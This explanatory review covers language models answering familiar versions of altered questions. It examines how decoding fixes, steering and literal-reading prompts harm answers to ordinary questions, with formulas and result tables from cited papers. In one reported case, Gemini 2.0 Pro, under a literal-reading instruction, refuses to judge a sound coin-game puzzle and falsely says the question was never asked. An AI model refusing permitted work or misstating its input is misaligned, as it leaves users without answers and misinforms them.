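# Overcorrection: What It Costs to Push Language Models Toward the Literal Prompt

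## Prior override, its fixes, and what overcorrection means

A large language model learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing, in which well-known puzzles, textbook exercises and proverbs recur, nearly always with the same answers. When someone changes a detail of a familiar question, the model sometimes gives the answer to the familiar version anyway. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language test of this weakness made up of paired questions. One question asks when two cars will meet if they set off at the same moment from cities 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The answer is 300 ÷ 130 hours, or about 2.3. The other question changes only the directions, so that the cars drive away from each other and never meet, but models still compute a meeting time.

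"Opposite directions" is arguably ambiguous, since two cars approaching each other also point opposite ways, and one of GPT-4.5's replies included this objection. So Yan and colleagues rewrote the question with the eastern car driving east and the western car driving west, and OpenAI's o1 model failed again. In another of their pairs, a boat that makes 15 km/h in still water travels downstream for eight hours on a 3 km/h current. In the altered version, the boat drifts, so it covers only 24 km and needs two hours to get back. o1 still added the boat's own speed to the current's, got 144 km, and answered twelve hours for the return.

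A model's prior is what it expects from training, before the prompt (the text someone gives it) has had an effect. The prior usually makes the model useful, because it supplies the grammar, the facts and the usual way of solving a kind of problem. Prior override, the failure in the two examples, happens when the model follows its prior over the wording of the prompt and answers a more familiar question. The question about the cars driving apart is an altered input, and its familiar counterpart is an ordinary input. Together they form a matched pair, which is two inputs that differ only in the alteration, each with its own correct answer.

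Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, offer a way to detect a prior this strong. Split the prompt into a task description T and the data D, run the model once on both and once on D alone, and compare the probabilities of the possible outputs. If

$$p(\text{output} \mid T, D) \approx p(\text{output} \mid D),$$

the description made almost no difference, and D induces a "strong prior". One of their prompts has an instruction to view numbers as text and not to compute, followed by a request for the first digit of 23+63. Read as text, that digit is 2. The sum is 86, so a model that ignores the instruction answers 8. A strong prior in this sense is not yet an error, since ignoring the description costs nothing when the usual answer happens to be right.

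Prior override persists in newer models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from thirty well-known riddles. Without extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers), models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still often gave a clever answer where a plain one was enough.

### Fixes in the prompt

A fix is any instruction or decoding method meant to make the model follow the prompt instead of its prior. The simplest fixes are sentences that the user adds to the question. Yan and colleagues worried that models might mistake an altered detail for a typo and silently correct it, so they began the prompt by guaranteeing that the question contained no mistake and asking the model to "strictly follow the literal meaning of the problem".

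A warning presents the question as doubtful, whereas the literal-reading instruction presents it as sound. *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) used the warning "Note that this problem may be unsolvable or has no solution". *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) explicitly asked models to check a problem's premises for errors. Both the instruction and the warning direct the model to the exact wording, and either can lead it to find faults that aren't there.

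Other prompts have the model go through the question again. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) presents the question twice, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) repeats the prompt, and *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) has the model restate the question in its own words before it answers.

### Fixes in the decoding

Another fix leaves the prompt alone and changes how the program picks words. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token may be a whole word or a piece of one. Decoding turns these probabilities into text. It picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text so far. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token.

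Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, or CAD, for prompts that contain a question and a supplied text. In their example the supplied document listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the model LLaMA still answered "Two" to the question of how many World Cups Argentina had won. CAD runs the model twice at every step, with the document and without it, and gives each candidate word *w* a new score:

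$$\text{score}(w) = p_{\text{with text}}(w) \times \left[\frac{p_{\text{with text}}(w)}{p_{\text{without text}}(w)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

The factor in front is the probability the model would ordinarily have used. The fraction in brackets measures what the text contributed, and is above 1 for words the text made more likely and below 1 for words it made less likely. The denominator stands in for the prior. A larger exponent α gives the fraction more weight, while at α = 0 the bracket equals 1 and decoding is unchanged. The program then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

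As an invented example, suppose a model gives "Two" a probability of 0.80 and "Three" 0.10 without the document, and 0.50 and 0.40 with it. Ordinary decoding still picks "Two". At α = 1, "Two" scores 0.50 × (0.50/0.80) ≈ 0.31 and "Three" scores 0.40 × (0.40/0.10) = 1.60, so "Three" wins. "Three" scores higher here at any α above about 0.12. Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for texts that contradict the prior and 0.5 for summaries.

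The same rule looks simpler in terms of logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities:

$$(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}_{\text{with text}} - \alpha\,\text{logit}_{\text{without text}}$$

CAD extrapolates from the shift that adding the text causes in the model's predictions. It moves them further from the model's prior in the same direction, doubling the total shift at α = 1. CAD has no effect at any value of α if adding the text didn't change the predictions.

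Douglas and colleagues use an equivalent formula, but their second run leaves out the task description instead of a document. Both versions require someone to decide which part of the prompt to remove. This is easy when a question comes with a news report, but much less clear for the two cars, where the decisive words are in the middle of the question. These methods also need the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Tao and Agrawal (2026) could not run them on two OpenAI models in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* for that reason.

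### Overcorrection and its five forms

Overcorrection is harm that a fix does to inputs the model would have handled well without it. *ADACAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a document that says France has hosted the Summer Olympics twice. The model's training data contained the same number, so nothing needed correcting, but CAD at α = 1 still produced a wrong answer. Researchers disagree about how much overcorrection to expect. Some hold that a push of fixed strength makes it unavoidable. Others hold that adjusting the push to each input removes most of it, or that capable or suitably trained models hardly suffer from it.

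The harm takes five forms. In the clearest, the model treats a sound question as flawed. RoR-Bench contains an ordinary puzzle in which a stranger proposes a coin game. She pays you 3 yuan if both coins show heads and 1 yuan if both show tails, and otherwise you pay her 2. The solver has to decide whether the game is fair. Under the literal-reading instruction, Gemini 2.0 Pro replied that this depends on the definition of "fair" and declined to answer.

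The same reply contained an invented alteration, a claim about the text that the text does not support. Gemini wrote that the problem never asked whether the game was fair, but the problem ends with that question. Invented alterations should be treated separately from mere suspicion, because a user who believes the reply will be misinformed about their own question.

Neglected knowledge is the typical risk of decoding methods. Tao and Agrawal give the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, paired with a passage that names Michael Gambon. The model answers "Michael Gambon" with or without the passage, but under CAD it answers "Richard Harris". The formula can produce this error. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that adding the passage lowers Gambon's probability from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises Harris's from 0.01 to 0.15. At α = 1, Gambon scores about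 0.71 and Harris 2.25, because CAD discounts the prior even though it was right.

Tao and Agrawal use "neutral regression" for cases where a model replaces a correct answer even though the passage gives it no good reason to. The term is broader than overcorrection because it measures change from the answer the model gives without a passage. In another of their examples, the model correctly says that the United States normalised relations with China on January 1, 1979, but abandons that date when given a passage that mentions 1978. This also happens under ordinary decoding, so the error comes from the passage and doesn't count as overcorrection, which covers only errors the fix adds.

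CAD can make the text worse in longer outputs because it raises a word's score when the word's probability rises, even if the word remains very unlikely. A word that goes from one chance in 100,000 to one in 1,000 has its score multiplied by a hundred at α = 1, and a few such words are enough to spoil a sentence. Douglas and colleagues warn that a large α also amplifies random error in the model's logits.

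The remaining drawback is extra computation. CAD needs two passes through the model, so it takes about twice as much computation as regular decoding (*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, 2025). Instructions add computation when they lengthen the answer. Li and colleagues measure this by dividing the average length of answers to flawed problems that include the request to check by the average length of answers to the sound originals. This ratio mixes the effect of the request with the effect of the flaw.

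### Four outcomes for one input

To find out whether a fix did harm, one has to run the same input with and without it. There are four possible results.

| | Right with the fix | Wrong with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without the fix** | right both times | broken |
| **Wrong without the fix** | repaired | wrong both times |

Average accuracy shows only the difference between the number of questions a fix repairs and the number it breaks. If a fix repairs 20 questions in a hundred and breaks 15, accuracy rises by five points, just as it would if the fix repaired five and broke none. Tao and Agrawal therefore score the questions that the model already answers correctly separately from those where the passage can correct a wrong answer.

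When decoding draws words at random, a model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, even without a fix. A single answer that changes from right to wrong after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix caused the change. Repeating each question or always choosing the most probable word helps with this problem. The table also doesn't record poorer text or added computation. An answer can be right both before and after a fix but take twice as much computation afterward.

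### Discrimination and threshold

A warning may improve a model's answers on altered inputs because the model now reads them better, or only because it now objects to almost everything. Two measures help to distinguish these cases. The hit rate is the share of altered inputs in which the model detects the alteration. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs in which it reports a problem that is not there. *RPCBench* (2026), a test of recommendation requests with faulty premises, includes clean counterparts because a model that criticises everything would get a perfect score on the faulty requests alone. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models can check claims about locations, gives the example of a model that answers "no" to every claim. Such a model makes no mistakes on the false claims but cannot tell them from the true ones.

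Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two rates. Imagine that each input leaves the model with some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Altered inputs yield more of it on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The model objects whenever the evidence passes a certain point, its threshold. Discrimination is how well the model tells altered from ordinary inputs, apart from how ready it is to object, and it corresponds to the distance between the centres of the curves:

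$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 1 and z(16%) ≈ −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a model's decision whether to act and gives the matching formula for the threshold, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A model with a high c needs a lot of evidence before it objects.

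In a hypothetical test with 100 altered and 100 ordinary questions, we could compare a model without any fix to the same model under each of two fixes.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Fix that only lowers the threshold | 61% | 20% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Fix that improves discrimination | 61% | 5% | 1.92 | 0.68 |

The two fixes score the same on altered questions alone, but the one that only lowers the threshold doesn't make the model any better at telling which questions are altered. It produces 31 more hits and 15 more false alarms. Overall accuracy wouldn't reveal this problem either, because it rises from 62.5% to 70.5% on this test, a gain that depends on half of the questions being altered.

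The formula for d′ assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a variant for curves of different widths, but it requires more than one pair of rates. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so small tests need a correction before anyone can compute d′.

A more common obstacle is a missing count. Li and colleagues prepared each problem in three versions: sound, flawed, and flawed with a request to check the premises. This design gives the hit rate with and without the request, but it can't give the false-alarm rate with the request because they never added the request to a sound problem.

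## The case that fixed-strength decoding must harm ordinary inputs

Context-aware decoding applies the same α to every input, and it moves the model's predictions away from the prior whether the prior is right or wrong. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a mathematical argument that no fixed α above zero is safe for every input.

### What the algebra proves

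Jiang and colleagues treat CAD as one member of a family of methods. Write p_prior for the model's probabilities without the supplied text and p_text for its probabilities with it. Every method in the family gives a word *w* a new probability

$$q(w) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(w)^{\,1-\tau} \times p_{\text{text}}(w)^{\,\tau}$$

where ∝ means that the program still has to rescale the results. At τ = 0 the text has no influence, τ = 1 is ordinary decoding with the text in the prompt, and values in between mix the two. CAD is the same formula with τ = 1 + α. Any positive α therefore puts τ above 1, where the exponent on the prior becomes negative and a word loses score for having been likely without the text.

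Jiang and colleagues also prove that a distribution with τ above 1 exactly solves an optimisation problem that rewards closeness to the predictions made with the text and distance from the prior. For CAD at α = 1, distance from the prior counts half as much as closeness to the text predictions. The reward for distance from the prior is the same whether the prior is right or wrong.

The effect is easier to follow for two words at a time. The log-odds of one word over another are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so they are positive when the first word is more likely, negative when it is less likely, and zero when the words are tied. The rescaling cancels out of the ratio, which leaves a straight line:

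$$\text{log-odds}(\tau) = (1-\tau) \times \text{prior log-odds} + \tau \times \text{text log-odds}$$

At α = 1 this is twice the text log-odds minus the prior log-odds. To use invented numbers for the World Cup question from the previous section, suppose the log-odds of "Three" (right) over "Two" (wrong) are −2 without the document and −0.5 with it. The document helps, but ordinary decoding still answers "Two". CAD gives 2 × (−0.5) − (−2) = +1, so it answers "Three".

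On the Dumbledore question, suppose the log-odds of "Michael Gambon" (right) over "Richard Harris" (wrong) are +5 without the passage and +2 with it. Gambon is then ahead by about 148 to 1 without the passage and 7 to 1 with it. CAD gives 2 × 2 − 5 = −1, which makes Harris the more likely answer even though Gambon was well ahead in both runs.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the value of τ at which the preference reverses:

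$$\tau^{*} = \frac{\text{prior log-odds}}{\text{prior log-odds} - \text{text log-odds}}$$

| | Prior log-odds | Text log-odds | CAD at α = 1 | Reverses at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Cups | −2 | −0.5 | +1 (repaired) | α ≈ 0.33 |
| Dumbledore | +5 | +2 | −1 (broken) | α ≈ 0.67 |

Any α between 0.33 and 0.67 gets both questions right, so the algebra alone doesn't prove that a fixed strength must do harm in practice. When both runs prefer the same word, CAD reverses the preference if the text log-odds have shrunk to less than α/(1+α) of the prior log-odds. That threshold is a half at α = 1, a third at α = 0.5 and a fifth at α = 0.25. The condition is the same whether the reversal fixes an answer or breaks one, because the formula doesn't depend on which word is correct. A harmless α therefore exists only if, on real inputs, the right answers that both runs share keep a larger fraction of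 their lead than the wrong answers that need overturning.

A passage that confirms an answer can still lower its log-odds. A model that knows the answer may have only one serious candidate until the passage introduces other names, dates and phrasings, all of which can gain some probability. Jiang and colleagues call inputs on which the prior and the text are both right agreement cases. They write that the answer in these cases reverses only "far" above τ = 1, but their formula guarantees only that the reversal lies above 1. If the passage cuts the log-odds from +5 to +0.5, the answer flips at an α of about 0.11.

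### Conflicting and non-conflicting passages

Wang and colleagues were the first to measure this harm clearly, in 2024. They used two sets of edited passages, both derived from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. Longpre and colleagues built the conflicting set, NQ-SWAP, in 2021 by replacing the true answer in each passage with a substitute. For a question about how many episodes the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has, the original passage gives 23 and the NQ-SWAP passage gives 10, and a model has to answer 10 to be marked correct.

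To build the non-conflicting set, NQ-SYNTH, Wang and colleagues sampled 500 questions, had the model Llama3-70B answer each one without a passage, and replaced the true answer in the passage with the model's. Llama3-70B answered that the season had 22 episodes, so the passage now gives 22 and the scoring counts 22 as correct. That number is wrong, but the test only requires the passage and the prior to agree.

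| Accuracy of Llama3-70B (%) | Conflicting | Non-conflicting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6 | 88.2 | 69.9 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 71.8 |

CAD gained 28 points where the passage contradicted the model's prior answer and lost 24 where the passage agreed with it. The average rose by about two points, which hides both changes. The non-conflicting questions were about as easy as such questions can be, since the passage contained the answer the model had already given without it. However, these are net changes over whole sets, and Wang and colleagues didn't use matched pairs to compare the sets question by question.

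Wang and colleagues found that CAD reordered the likeliest tokens about as much on non-conflicting passages as on conflicting ones. In theory it should have left the non-conflicting inputs nearly alone, since a text that agrees with the model's prior should change the predictions little. They compared the order of the 20 most probable tokens at each step before and after CAD's adjustment, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.56 on conflicting passages and 0.57 on non-conflicting ones.

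This check measures disturbance, not all of which is harmful. Swapping the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates counts as much as swapping the first and second, but won't change the answer. Still, the check shows that CAD's built-in safeguard hardly works. A likely reason is that adding a passage changes the topic, the vocabulary and the expected form of the reply, as well as the model's view of the answer. In this experiment, the prompt without the passage also left out the instruction to answer "using only the references listed above". CAD amplifies all of these differences together.

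### Tuning the strength

A defender of CAD could reply that α = 1 was the wrong setting, since Shi and colleagues themselves found that 0.5 generally gave good results. Wang and colleagues tested this by choosing the best α for each of five question sets, using 500 training questions per set. The sets were Natural Questions, TriviaQA (trivia), PopQA (little-known people and things), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several documents) and TabMWP (arithmetic on tables).

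| Accuracy of Llama3-8B (%) | Ordinary decoding | CAD, α = 1 | Tuned CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.63 | 35.96 | 44.35 (α = 0.25) |
| TriviaQA | 85.70 | 40.20 | 79.60 (α = 0.25) |
| PopQA | 80.51 | 74.27 | 78.19 (α = 0.25) |
| HotpotQA | 51.42 | 39.53 | 46.81 (α = 0.5) |
| TabMWP | 52.20 | 26.60 | 46.90 (α = 0.5) |
| Average | 62.89 | 43.31 | 59.17 |

Wang and colleagues compared tuned CAD only with their own adaptive method, so the ordinary-decoding column comes from another of their tables. Its average is the mean of the five scores. The figures support most of the defender's reply, since tuning recovers about four fifths of what CAD lost at α = 1. But tuned CAD still scores below ordinary decoding on all five sets, although by only 0.3 points on Natural Questions.

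This result is strange. Ordinary decoding is CAD at α = 0, so a search that included zero and chose well could not have done worse. The search probably left out zero, which would be reasonable for comparing versions of CAD, but then the table doesn't show what a user would lose by tuning properly. That user would have turned CAD off for this model on these questions, and so lost the repairs too.

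A strength that is safe for one model can be harmful for another. Jiang and colleagues ran CAD at four strengths on agreement cases. At α = 0.25, accuracy rose slightly for Mistral-7B, from 82.75% to 83.75%, and fell slightly for Llama2-13B, from 93.75% to 92%. It fell much further for Qwen2.5-7B, from 86% to 73.5%, and for Llama3-8B, from 64.75% to 41.5%. At α = 0.5, all four models did worse than under ordinary decoding, and each further increase lowered their accuracy again.

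### Runaway answers, early stops and filler

CAD can replace a correct answer with a rival, as in the Dumbledore example. Jiang and colleagues found that it also spoils answers by making them too long, too short or meaningless. To find facts each model could recall, they asked it three versions of a question without a passage and kept the fact only if the model reliably answered all three correctly. They then supplied a passage that supported the answer, and ran 400 of these agreement cases per model.

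| Agreement cases, exact match (%) | Ordinary decoding | CAD, α = 1 | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 64.75 | 21.25 | continues after the answer |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.00 | 36.25 | stops partway through the answer |
| Mistral-7B | 82.75 | 25.00 | writes filler |

The problem with length follows from the same straight line as before. At every step one of the candidates is a special token that ends the text, and CAD treats it like any other word. The log-odds of continuing rather than stopping become

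$$\text{text log-odds} + \alpha \times (\text{text log-odds} - \text{prior log-odds})$$

If the passage makes continuing a little more likely, CAD adds to that shift in proportion to α, with no upper limit. It does the same if the passage makes stopping more likely.

When Jiang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B which country has the most pyramids, it answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, a setting that mixes the prior with the text. Under CAD, it went on to copy a whole sentence from the passage, including an estimate of the number of pyramids. Qwen2.5-7B instead cut answers short, giving "Greenland" for "Greenland shark" and "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming". Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores, the bare word "Instructions:" and a copyright notice from the website BrainMass after CAD boosted tokens that were very unlikely without the passage.

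Jiang and colleagues attribute Qwen's early stops to a prior that already favours stopping. This doesn't fit their formula, because a high prior probability lowers a word's score when τ is above 1. Their general result suggests instead that the passage itself made stopping more likely and CAD exaggerated the change.

The outputs in the table have similar scores but would harm a user to different degrees. The long reply about Sudan is right, while "Alexander" is wrong, or at best unfinished, and a row of underscores is useless. Exact match marks the Sudan reply as wrong because it accepts only the reference answer, so Llama3-8B's fall of 43.5 points overstates how much knowledge was lost. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit for shared words, fell from 73.9 to 37.9, but it also penalises extra words.

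CAD did badly even on correction cases, where the text is right and the prior is wrong, although Shi and colleagues designed it for these inputs. Exact match fell from 59.5% to 21.75% for Llama3-8B, from 89.5% to 25.75% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 91.25% to 70.5% for Mistral-7B. Ordinary decoding already followed the passage in most of these cases, so CAD had few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that it could change. This is consistent with the algebra, because CAD can correct an answer only if the model still prefers the wrong word after reading the text, as in the World Cup example.

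A simple filter that excludes unlikely tokens would probably prevent some of this damage. Douglas and colleagues point out that an earlier method, which contrasts a large model with a small one, uses such a filter to keep out noise. CAD as Shi and colleagues defined it scores the whole vocabulary. The filter would probably have kept the underscores out of Mistral's output. It would not have preserved the answer "Gambon", because "Harris" is plausible enough to pass it.

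### Summaries and other cases where CAD helped

The evidence for CAD is strongest in summarization. Shi and colleagues tested eight models at α = 0.5 on two collections of news articles, CNN-DM and XSum, and CAD improved every score they reported. For LLaMA-30B on CNN-DM, overlap with the human-written summary (ROUGE-L) rose from 25.8 to 31.8, and an automatic measure of factual accuracy (FactKB) rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

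Some of this gain may depend on how the program chose words. Shi and colleagues drew them at random from the more likely candidates, which can introduce unlikely details. Wang and colleagues always took the most probable word, and for Llama3-70B the benefit on news articles disappeared. On CNN-DM, its ROUGE-L fell from 24.93 to 24.76, and its AlignScore, which estimates how well the source supports a summary, from 91.44 to 91.01. Results for other models were mixed. On XSum, Mistral-7B's AlignScore rose from 58.76 to 84.94, while Llama2-13B's fell from 85.23 to 82.41.

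CAD clearly helped on TofuEval, a test that asks models to summarize the discussion of one topic in an interview or meeting. About a quarter of the topics are marginal, meaning participants mention them only in passing. With Llama3-70B, AlignScore rose from 76.66 to 83.93 overall, and from 61.19 to 73.58 on marginal topics. With Llama3-8B, the overall score rose from 68.17 to 83.40.

These results make sense if CAD does harm only when the model's predictions without the document are already correct. In summarisation, those predictions are generic, because the model has only an instruction to summarise a missing text. Nearly everything specific in a good summary has to come from the document, so CAD has few correct predictions to overturn. The lower α also reduces the harm.

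However, AlignScore measures whether the source supports the text, so a copied sentence scores well even if it summarises nothing. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the model had to summarise what a city council meeting covered about the fiscal year 2016. Under CAD, it copied a line of the transcript almost word for word, then continued with a speech by someone who doesn't appear in the transcript.

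Shi and colleagues' results on the unaltered Natural Questions challenge the case against CAD more directly. With the original passages, CAD raised accuracy for all six of their models that had no instruction training. LLaMA-13B, for example, went from 22.3% to 33.6%. Wang and colleagues later found the opposite for Llama3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 44.63% to 35.96%.

The models' starting accuracy probably explains much of the difference. The six older models answered only 22 to 32% of the questions correctly with the answer in front of them, so CAD had many wrong answers to correct and few right ones to spoil. The other two models that Shi and colleagues tested, both versions of FLAN-T5, started at 81.8% and 85.5%, and CAD lowered their scores by 1.5 and 3 points. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's training on Natural Questions, which also explains its high starting scores.

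Instruction training, which teaches a model to do as the prompt asks, seems to reduce the harm in some tests. Wang and colleagues tested four models with and without this training on the five question sets from the tuning experiment. CAD at α = 1 lowered the average scores of the models without it by 9 to 28 points. For the instruction-trained versions, the average change ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 4.2.

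Jiang and colleagues found much larger losses on their agreement cases. The instruction-trained Llama3-8B fell from 89.75% to 53.25% and Mistral-7B from 80% to 59.25%. Even under ordinary decoding, the base Llama3-8B scored 85.7% on TriviaQA in Wang and colleagues' tests and 54.4% in Jiang and colleagues', so the two groups evidently prompted or scored the models differently. The exact size of a loss in either paper is therefore not very informative. But both papers found that CAD at α = 1 made most models worse on questions they could already answer.

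### Leaving out the instruction instead of the document

Douglas and colleagues designed prior-aware decoding for models that ignore an instruction. It is the variant of CAD whose second run leaves out the task instruction. Suppose the instruction is to write out the alphabet without the letter D, and the output so far is "A B C". Without the instruction, "D" is almost certain to come next. With it, "D" may still be the most likely letter, but by a smaller margin. The method amplifies the difference between the two runs until "E" becomes more likely than "D".

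Douglas and colleagues tried this on eleven models and four sets of tasks. Besides altered sequences like the alphabet, they included swapping the meanings of two words, breaking off a repeating pattern, and repeating a sentence that contains a competing command without obeying it. At α = 2, the method beat ordinary decoding in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. The paper's text reports an average gain of 30 percentage points, but the 44 results in its table average about 15.

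In all four sets the familiar continuation is wrong, so pushing the models away from it will almost certainly help. None of the sets included ordinary tasks, such as writing out the whole alphabet, which would test whether the models now leave out a letter. The experiment therefore shows that prior-aware decoding corrects errors, but it doesn't measure how many new ones the method causes on ordinary tasks.

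The theory that Douglas and colleagues offer gives some reason for concern. They treat a model's predictions as a blend of the correct continuation, with weight γ, and the distracting one, with weight 1 − γ. The strength that exactly undoes the blend is

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

α* is 1 for an even blend, 0.25 if the correct continuation has a weight of 0.8, and 0 if the model already reads the prompt properly (γ = 1). Douglas and colleagues warn that values well above α* can "severely impair" a model. γ surely varies from prompt to prompt, so an α that suits a badly misread prompt is too large for an ordinary one.

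One of the three losses looks like an instance of this. On the task of breaking off a pattern, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct fell from 28.5% to 24.4%. The instruction already had a large effect on this model. Adding it moved the predictions by 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.12 for any other model measured on that task. Douglas and colleagues suggest that there may have been no strong prior to remove. But on the tasks with a rival command, the instruction also moved the predictions by 0.78 on average, and prior-aware decoding at α = 2 still helped every model. A large effect of the instruction therefore does not reliably predict that the method will do harm.

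### Steering inside the model

CAD and prior-aware decoding adjust the final probabilities. Steering acts earlier, by changing the numbers a model passes between its layers. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single direction in these numbers controls whether a model answers from the prompt or from its prior. Shifting the numbers along that direction could make a model answer "London" after reading that the capital of France is now London.

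Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, tried to use this direction against other kinds of prior override. They tested Llama 3 8B on two tasks in which common answers displace correct ones: counting repeated letters, where the model favoured multiples of ten, and forming acronyms from the first letters of words, where it favoured common words. Steering the model toward the prompt lowered its accuracy from 11.5% to 9.5% on counting and from 12.8% to 3.9% on acronyms. Other steering strengths only lowered accuracy.

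Zhang and colleagues describe the impact as minimal, which is fair for counting but not for acronyms, where the model lost more than two thirds of its correct answers. They also tried removing a direction that tracks word frequency, which raised counting accuracy to 19.8% and lowered acronym accuracy to 6.7%. The model could count better than this, since it reached 49.2% when the prompt simply told it not to rely on its prior knowledge.

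The steering experiments used only tasks on which the prior misleads the model, so they can't show how much steering harms ordinary inputs. They do suggest that prior override isn't a single fault that one steering direction can fix. A direction that makes a model accept a new capital for France doesn't make it count letters correctly, and it made a weak model do worse on acronyms.

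## The case that warnings and literal-reading instructions make models suspicious of sound questions

An instruction has no adjustable parameter like α, and no formula predicts how it will change a model's response to a given question, so the case against warnings and literal-reading instructions rests on experiments. The claim is that a sentence such as "this problem may be unsolvable" can lower a model's threshold for objecting without making it better at telling altered questions from sound ones. The model then objects to more of both. An experiment can show this only if it uses the same instruction on both kinds of question, and few do.

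### Literal reading on RoR-Bench

Yan and colleagues did test both kinds. For the text part of RoR-Bench, annotators collected 158 puzzles that leading models could usually solve. Most came from blogs and children's puzzle collections. The annotators then changed as few words as possible in each puzzle so that it needed a completely different solution. Moderators checked every pair for errors and ambiguity.

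Yan and colleagues had 23 models answer every question five times, and ran two of the models both with and without extended thinking. GPT-4o marked each reply right or wrong against a reference answer. It too found fault with the altered problem, instead of marking the reply, unless its prompt told it not to question the reference answer.

The models then answered all the questions again with the literal-reading instruction at the start. On average, the instruction raised accuracy on altered questions by about 5 points and lowered it on the originals by 3.24 points.

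| Accuracy (%), without → with the instruction | Ordinary | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.08 → 86.21 | 29.87 → 41.01 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 85.95 → 87.09 | 24.94 → 31.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.46 → 86.08 | 22.66 → 26.33 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.89 → 78.99 | 26.59 → 37.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.34 → 72.41 | 26.83 → 35.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.67 → 61.77 | 21.39 → 27.47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.90 → 44.43 | 20.89 → 31.89 |

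Hardly any of the models had a loss close to the average. Gemini 2.0 Pro lost more than 37 points, about half of the total loss across all 25 rows of the full table. The median loss was 0.78 points, or about six of each model's 790 answers, and six rows showed a small gain. For most of these models, the instruction did little or no harm on ordinary questions.

Gemini's accuracy still collapsed when Yan and colleagues repeated the test without random sampling. With the model choosing the most probable word at every step, its accuracy on the original questions fell from 78.48% to 41.14%. Some of the smaller changes were less stable. o3-mini had gained a point in the main test but now lost 2.5 points, or four questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points, compared with 0.3 before.

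A model's gain on altered questions poorly predicts its loss on the original ones. On altered questions, o1, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Pro each gained about 11 points, but their scores on the originals changed by +0.1, −1.9 and −37.5 points, respectively.

The instruction seems to have done less harm on ordinary questions when models used extended thinking. Gemini 2.0 Flash's loss fell from 11.9 points to 2.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 4.9 to 0.8. The gains on altered questions also fell, from 6.1 points to 3.4 for Gemini and from 8.6 to 4.2 for Claude. In both models the loss shrank by a larger proportion than the gain, which may not fit the explanation that the instruction has less influence on a model that reasons at length.

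### Why a fair question looked unfair

Yan and colleagues print only one example in which the instruction spoils a model's answer to an original question. It is the coin game from the first section, which Gemini declined to judge without a definition of "fair". A game is ordinarily called fair if neither player has an advantage, and that definition is enough to work out the answer.

The players choose which side of the coin to show. Suppose the stranger shows heads three times in eight, in no predictable order. If you show heads, you win 3 yuan with probability 3/8 and lose 2 with probability 5/8, so your average result is 9/8 − 10/8 = −1/8. If you show tails, you win 1 yuan with probability 5/8 and lose 2 with probability 3/8, so the average is again −1/8. The game is unfair because you lose an eighth of a yuan per round on average, whatever you do. It would be fair if both players tossed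 their coins instead.

The puzzle is therefore sound, and solving it takes some thought but no special definition of fairness. Yan and colleagues write that models under the instruction often became "too strict" about how a problem was expressed. They don't count how often this happened, so the paper doesn't show how much of Gemini's 37-point loss came from refusals and how much from ordinary wrong answers.

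This instruction probably makes models suspicious because it demands strictness. Most everyday questions leave something undefined, so a model that looks for exact meanings will find gaps in nearly all of them. The effect is odd because the instruction begins with an assurance that nothing is wrong with the question, which should make a model less likely to suspect a problem.

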